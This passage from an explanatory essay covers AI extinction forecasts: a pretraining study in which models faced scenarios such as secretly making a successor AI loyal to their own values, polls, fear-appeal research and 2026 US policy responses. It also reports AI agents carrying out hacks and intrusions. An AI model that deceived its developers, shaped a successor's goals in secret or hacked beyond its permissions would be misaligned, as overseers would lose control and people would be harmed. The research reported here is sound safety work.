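These are good reasons to include Meta and China in an agreement and to check that everyone keeps to it, but they don't show that either would refuse to join. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, does claim that China would refuse. In a 2024 report he urged the United States to race towards AGI because he thought the Chinese Communist Party would hold back only if America had an obviously superior position. Häggström replies that Aschenbrenner doesn't adequately explain why that would be so.

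Häggström also notes that Aschenbrenner is optimistic about solving alignment, which helps explain why he recommends a race. Someone who distrusts the rival and expects the winner to control the technology has good reason to race, but that reason disappears if a superintelligence would kill whoever built it, however untrustworthy the rival. A high p(doom) can therefore be an argument against racing, as long as listeners understand that winning wouldn't protect them.

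### What AI systems learn from the warnings

Public pessimism might also affect AI systems directly. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to be more helpful and safer. If much of the writing about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power, a model responding as an AI assistant may behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, and ran the first controlled test of it in *Alignment Pretraining*.

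The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the text, which they replaced with other material. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems behaving well in similar situations.

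The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI system designing its own successor can either make it share its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effects would carry over to kinds of situations the documents hadn't covered.

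| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made harmful choices less common, which supports Turner's hypothesis. The extra documents about bad behaviour raised the rate by only six percentage points, from 45% to 51%, in the situations they covered and had no effect on the others. A model that chose at random would make the harmful choice half the time, so neither rate shows much of a tendency either way. The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

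All four models then went through the same further training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the harmful choice 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the damage remained after the further training.

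These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than using tools over a long task, so the results may not carry over to the systems people worry about most.

The study tested text about how AI systems behave, not published probabilities, and no two models differed only in whether they had been trained on p(doom) figures. The sentence "Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%" contains almost nothing about how an AI assistant acts, so it would probably have less effect than a story about an AI system that deceives its makers. But people who explain their p(doom) often tell such stories. The researchers based the question about designing a successor on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which an AI system deceives its makers.

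Developers can deal with the problem even if forecasters keep telling these stories. They can add examples of good behaviour to the training data, and removing discussion of AI as well brought little further benefit. Many of the added examples described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so they discussed the danger too. Adding them only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The models' average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. It would help less if forecasters stayed silent, because models would still learn from the decades of warnings and science fiction already published.

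## What people do after hearing about the risk

Researchers have started to study how people respond to warnings about AI catastrophe. Their work mostly measures what people believe after hearing a warning, and provides much less evidence on whether they act on it.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

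The main question, taken from AI Impacts, was about the chance of extinction or disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. It is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and it jumps by 20 points when that answer moves up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

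Most of those who raised their estimates had not already read a great deal about the topic:

| How much people had heard about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The newcomers had started with roughly the same estimates as everyone else, so they weren't just catching up. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been better at judging the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance.

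The share of the audience who felt very or completely sure of their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This audience was unusually worried even before Soares spoke, since only 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll agreed with the same statement, strongly or otherwise.

The study had no comparison group that heard a talk about something else. Some people would pick a different range an hour later anyway, though that alone would probably not produce 29 increases and only six decreases. People may also have raised their answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and felt that they should, which is harder to rule out. The survey's anonymity makes this less likely, but the speaker was also one of the two researchers.

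Kestin and Soares asked their questions straight after the event and didn't check whether the new beliefs lasted or whether anyone acted on them. Their study also can't show how people react to a published p(doom), because the audience heard an hour of arguments, while someone who reads "Hinton: 10–20%" in a headline sees only the number.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

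The extinction headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Its participants thought present harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

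Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about AI's other risks. Governments are different, because a legislature with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose what goes into it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open how extinction stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

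Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction creates hype, which brings in investment and leaves present harms neglected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. It adds that even if talk of extinction did attract investors, it wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

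Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development. Signing a petition is an action, though it takes little effort. The main text of their article reports results only for participants' beliefs.

### What people say would move them

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages about AI and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

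Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how quickly something that keeps doubling will grow, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite a well-publicised 2023 statement on the risk signed by leading scientists and executives. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

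This is limited evidence against using extinction to mobilise the general public. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked theme might move people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. In separate focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme might therefore lead more people to take training courses than to sign petitions.

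Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation, and they mention in a footnote that they were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They conclude that people like them are unusual. If so, a warning could have no effect on the average reader and still matter a great deal because of the few people it recruits. For example, a survey of 1,063 people would probably miss the effect of a message that persuades one reader in 10,000 to spend her career on AI safety.

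### Two polls and a trend that isn't there

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in late October, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The ten-point difference may not reflect a rise in fear, because the polls were worded differently.

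The two polls' questions were too different to show whether people had changed their minds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call it a moderate risk, but she wouldn't call extinction "somewhat likely". The second poll would count her as worried and the first wouldn't, even if her view had stayed the same.

The size of the change also depends on who counts as worried. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) divides the 63% into 17% who said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. If only the first two groups count as worried, the 2026 figure is 37%, and the same comparison shows a fall of 16 points.

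YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In an early poll of more than 20,000 people, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% in late 2024. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so chance may explain part of the rise since March. Concern evidently fell at some point while warnings about AI were becoming more common, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new warning increases concern.

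Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The question was about daily life, so people's fear of extinction could have grown without affecting their answers. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

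Wording affects what people seem to want as well as what they fear. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of Politico's 48% probably wanted a slowdown and chose a pause because it was the closest option.

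The Politico poll shows that groups with similar fears can differ on policy. Among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by only 44% to 40%. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Those voters might not see a higher p(doom) as a reason to stop.

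People can also believe the warnings without trusting the people who give them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% thought AI executives were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those executives.

### What vaccination campaigns found about fear

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades and have been able to compare what people say with what they do. Their studies concern vaccines, smoking and road safety, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

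In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on fear appeals. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that they found these appeals can change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and are particularly effective under certain conditions. One important condition, identified in an earlier analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, is that people believe they can do something to avert the threat. Fear also seems to work better for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for something they have to keep doing.

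*How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes Witte's theory of how people respond to warnings. A person who hears a warning judges how serious the threat is and whether she can do anything about it. If she thinks she can, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. This is close to the LessWrong optimist's worry that extreme pessimism makes people give up, but under Witte's theory even a very high risk can lead to action if people know what to do about it.

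People who hear only a p(doom) learn about the threat but not what they can do about it. Someone warned about tetanus can get vaccinated the same afternoon, but someone who hears that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone has no obvious next step. If she hears a pair of conditional forecasts, such as 5% with a treaty and 40% without one, she at least has something to ask her government for. Whether she asks probably depends on whether she thinks her government would listen.

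Even in health, people's attitudes often change without their behaviour changing. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus didn't change how many people got vaccinated. Fear appeals can also backfire. When researchers showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, it strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

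Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals are worth using. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this disagreement back decades and notes that critics think the appeals mostly make people defensive. The critics and Tannenbaum's team could both be right about different campaigns, because a campaign that offers an easy remedy would have different results from one that offers none.

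### Climate messages in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can prevent it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was meant to evoke negative emotions about climate change, another made the problem feel closer to home, and a third asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation. A control group read a literary passage.

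The researchers then asked participants whether they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies against it, and whether they would share a fact about it on social media. As a fourth measure, participants could do a tedious task, searching through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

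The gloomy climate message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest effect in the study. But no message led people to plant more trees than the control group, and the gloomy one seemed to lead them to plant fewer. Other messages produced the largest gains in belief and policy support, which were 2.3 and 2.6 points on scales of 0 to 100. Among people who doubted climate change or were only moderately convinced, the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies.

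The messages that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest to read or complete, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five of the other messages appeared to increase planting, but some of the negative effects remained.

Applied to p(doom), these results suggest that alarming forecasts will spread quickly but lead people to put in little effort. A resignation post with over 110 million views fits that pattern. However, most participants already believed strongly in climate change, so there was little room to convince them further, whereas many people are only now hearing the arguments about AI. Sharing may also matter more for AI, because a shared post might reach someone who can reduce the danger from superintelligence, which nobody can do by searching through numbers.

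Personal figures don't necessarily change behaviour more than general ones. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of messages, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, even though environmental agencies widely promote the method.

### Careers, savings and activism

Some people have changed their lives because of what they believe about AI. Coxon gave up his job, and several readers of "Death with Dignity" said they would start working on alignment. These cases show that strong reactions happen, but not how common they are or whether a probability estimate caused them. Coxon, for example, knew the companies from the inside and could learn that his colleagues were afraid without reading a survey.

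Even if most people who accept a high p(doom) carry on as before, they may still be sincere. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. By her estimate, she still has a 90% chance of needing a pension, so she should save almost as much as she did before.

The same goes for her career. Suppose that by moving into AI safety she could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. That would save about eight lives on average, an excellent reason to move if she cares about strangers. But her own chance of survival would rise by just one in a billion, so fear for her own life gives her almost no reason to change jobs, however high the forecast risk.

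Someone who hears about the risk has more reason to support a policy than to act alone, because voting or signing a petition takes little effort and a law would apply to everyone else too. That may be why so many Americans tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down while searches about AI extinction stay low. This would also make surveys of policy support a better guide to the effect of warnings than counts of people who have changed careers, at least if politicians pay attention to the surveys.

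Neither the Harvard study nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether the size of a p(doom) estimate matters. Researchers could give similar groups of people the same article with a p(doom) of 1%, 10% or 50%, or with no number, and count how many later write to their representatives. Few people would write, so if the rates were 2% in one group and 3% in another, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had about 1,200 participants.

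Even that experiment would measure only the public's reaction. A forecast that had no effect on the participants could still change the outcome by persuading a president or the head of an AI company, and researchers can't test that by randomly assigning forecasts to such leaders.

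## What happened after the warnings of September 2026

In one week of September 2026, many American politicians heard Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. What they and the AI companies did over the next three months gives some evidence about whether publishing such an estimate changes what institutions do, though much weaker evidence than an experiment would.

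### From a resignation to a White House accord

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been there only four months and gave up his shares by leaving. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He did not give a probability in any of his widely quoted lines.

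Hubinger published his estimate of over 10% the next day. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem, CBS News reported. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, warned that extinction could come in the next few years but didn't give a probability.

Politicians responded within hours. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called Coxon's comments "highly disturbing" and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and Ted Lieu, a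 Democratic congressman from California, promoted his bill to make developers build in a "kill switch". Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, while the Republican leaders of both chambers showed little sign of hurrying.

On 10 September President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports that he agreed China was a danger and said the government would always have something to stop a robot it didn't like. Senator Ted Cruz told Politico that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. He argued that the United States was only about six months ahead, so if the government shut down the American industry, China would overtake it and leave Americans defenceless.

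Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Two days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, disagreed mildly. He said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). He wanted a "light touch", and he too said that the country was in a race with China. By 23 September he was telling reporters that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails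 (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump had moved in 15 days from rejecting guardrails to signing a document that recommends some. He may have been responding to public alarm, but a non-binding accord is also an easy way to calm the public.

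### What became of the bills

Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, were working on a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes about how far the bill should go. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled and the committee wouldn't act before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

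John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, had already tried a quicker route on 16 September, when he sought to advance a bill requiring an AI kill switch by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his objection that the rule might cover search engines and doctors' prescription software. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

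Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, presented their ban on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass. It was still in committee in early November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

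Congress's vote on AI that September was about the cost of powering data centres. The House passed a bill by 417 votes to 3, but it stalled in the Senate, where most Democrats objected that it was optional (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centers, the answers don't show how many people were voting about extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), which suggests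 that power bills, noise and land use mattered to many of them.

| Measure | First known public step | Last reported position, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill on oversight of advanced models) | Draft in June | One sponsor rewriting it, no new text |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | 23 July | In committee |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (Senate) | Earlier version, before September | Talks stalled; Cruz hopes for agreement in the next Congress |
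| Ban on superintelligence | 3 September | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill (Senate) | 16 September | Blocked |
| White House accord | 29 September | Signed, voluntary |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | 30 November | Announced, self-imposed |

Three months after the warnings, Congress had turned none of these proposals into law. That is a short time for Congress, but bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January have to start again. The new majority may do more. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, members of both parties founded an AI safety caucus, and several senators want a special committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes that Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about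 31 House Republicans.

The government can restrict the AI industry quickly when it already has the legal power. On 29 October the New York Times reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. Within four weeks the Commerce Department had issued a rule against a related loophole and added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist. Rules on catastrophic risk would mostly need a new law, so it would be unfair to expect Congress to act as quickly. Still, the administration's binding measures that autumn dealt with China's access to American chips, while its response to the extinction warnings was a voluntary accord.

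Anthropic made the most concrete change. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new model in research to improve its successors. He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would loosen as safeguards improve. The next day Amazon unveiled a large new model that anyone can download and modify, according to Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026).

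Amodei can't have learned anything about the danger from Hubinger's number, since he had publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25% a year earlier. Public alarm may have made a delay easier to announce, or more useful to the company's reputation. Six weeks is also short enough that a company might accept the delay for ordinary technical or commercial reasons.

### What the number added

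Cruz had heard a similar forecast long before Hubinger's. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 17 March 2025, he asked Elon Musk how likely AI was to annihilate humanity. Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years (The Spectator, *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*). Cruz retold the story on the television programme The View on 9 September 2026 and recalled his initial reaction as "Holy crap!!!" (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026).

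The chairman of the Senate committee that handles most AI bills had thus known for almost 18 months that a leading AI executive put the risk at least as high, over as short a period. Musk had said much the same to an audience in Riyadh in October 2024, and he repeated it to The Economist in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. None of these statements drew a reaction close to September's. Someone who has already heard "10 to 20%" learns very little from "over 10%", so the size of the figure can't explain the difference.

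The source of a forecast might affect how seriously people take it. Musk is known for bold predictions and owns a company that competes with Anthropic. Hubinger leads a team that works to make Anthropic's models safe, and he was agreeing with a man who had just given up his job and shares. A politician who had dismissed Musk's forecast could reasonably take Hubinger's more seriously, even though it was no higher.

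The percentage probably helped Hubinger's warning spread. Marks and Hubinger worked for the same company and posted similar warnings in the same week, but CBS News put Hubinger's "more than 10%" in its headline. Journalists may have preferred it because it was short and easy to compare with the risks of flying or surgery. Hubinger was also more senior, so the headlines don't prove that the percentage made the difference.

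Politicians also cited the older estimates. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and told his colleagues to listen to experts rather than take his word for it. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate, recent cyberattacks and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. The September warnings gave Sanders a larger audience for his proposed ban on superintelligent AI, but he had already floated it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, as Walker (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

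Cruz and Sanders also drew different conclusions from similar figures. Sanders wants to stop superintelligence. Cruz wants a law on catastrophic risks, but his main fear about going further is that China would take the lead. His remarks are consistent with the worry that warnings about AI's power encourage racing, but they don't prove it, because the argument about China is older than the warnings. Proof would require evidence that Cruz or Trump became more eager to race after hearing the warnings.

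The warnings put off at least one senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, who told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The Democrat also supported a special committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn about the subject.

### Other explanations for the alarm

The strongest rival explanation is that AI systems had recently done alarming things. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and no bill can be tied as closely to a published probability.

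The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not cover it.

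Any of three other circumstances would have made politicians pay more attention to a warning in September 2026 than to the same warning a year earlier. Employees of AI companies had published their July letter about pacing development. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, so anything its staff said about the company was financial news. The elections were eight weeks away, and voters were already angry about jobs, electricity prices and data centres.

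States had also begun to regulate AI developers before Coxon spoke. California and New York passed laws in late 2025 requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026 the Illinois Senate voted 52–5 for a similar bill that would add outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour, and OpenAI said it wanted to help create a national standard, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Reuters reported that on 9 September, the day after the resignation, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, but it had already supported such rules for months.

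At least four of the five bills in the table began before the frightening number appeared, so the number can't be why Congress started writing them. Even the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which seemed to gain momentum in the week of the warnings, was an earlier bill that Thune hoped to "reintroduce".

The order of events is compatible with a more modest effect. Kight and colleagues report that before the weekend of 12 September, much of Washington's AI debate was about data centres and their electricity use. By Monday, journalists were asking the Senate majority leader whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he answered seriously. The warnings appear to have changed what politicians had to talk about, and perhaps which existing bills they defended. But Coxon's post, Hubinger's support for it and Hubinger's percentage all appeared within about a day of one another, and the public record doesn't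 show how much of the effect came from the percentage.

### Two episodes from 2023

Two earlier episodes help a little, because in one a warning included no numerical estimate and in the other people gave their estimates in private.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no probability, so people with very different estimates could agree to it. Eight days later the British government announced an international summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park that November. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration there acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

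The declaration was not binding, but Britain also set up a public body, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026. It still depends on companies' cooperation, and CBS News reported that Anthropic hadn't shared its latest model with any security body outside the United States.

The statement may not have caused the summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement came out, and the release of GPT-4 that March had already alarmed many people. But the episode shows that a government can respond to a warning about extinction that contains no percentage.

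Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI for senators in 2023. At one on catastrophic risks that December, the hosts reportedly asked participants for their p(doom). The forums led to a 2024 report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the report for emphasising funding and saying little about guardrails. Several bipartisan AI bills then failed.

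Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the private format from the start, think secrecy was partly to blame, because journalists and voters didn't understand the proposals or see a need to act. The Senate has released no full record of the discussions, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers surprised any senator or changed a vote.

In 2023 a public warning without a number preceded a summit and a new testing body, and private numbers preceded a report and a series of failed bills. We can't tell from these two episodes what a number adds, because they also differed in publicity and country. A British prime minister can call a summit or fund an institute without the votes that a bill needs in the Senate. The episodes do show that politicians can act without a number, and that asking experts for their p(doom) isn't enough to produce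 a law.

The September warnings combined a numerical estimate with enormous publicity, but their binding results so far look more like those of the Senate forums than those of Bletchley Park. The publicity did make the warning common knowledge, which the forums couldn't do. In December 2023 a senator who heard an alarming estimate could assume that most voters and colleagues had never heard one. After September 2026 Cruz, Sanders and Thune each knew that the others had heard the warning, and that voters would ask what they had done about it.

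## When shared pessimism helps coordination and when it blocks it

The heads of the AI companies also know that their rivals have heard the warnings. Whether knowing this makes them more willing to hold back depends on what they are pessimistic about. They can be pessimistic about the danger, believing that building the technology without restraint will probably end in catastrophe, or about cooperation, believing that others won't hold back whatever their own company does.

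An executive can expect superintelligence to kill everyone, or expect her rivals never to stop building it, without believing both. If she expects the catastrophe but thinks her rivals would stop if she did, she has a good reason to propose a pause. If she instead thinks nobody else will ever stop, her fear gives her much less reason to hold back, because holding back alone may not prevent the catastrophe.

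The same message can spread both beliefs. Readers of Coxon's resignation post learned that AI developers were afraid of what they were building and were racing to build it anyway.

### A game with two developers

An invented game shows how the two beliefs interact. Two developers each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 6 points. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 10 points, for an average of 5. If at least one races, there is also a probability d of a catastrophe, in which each developer loses 20 points, even one that held back.

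| Average result for one developer | d = 10% | d = 30% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Both race | 3 | −1 | −5 |
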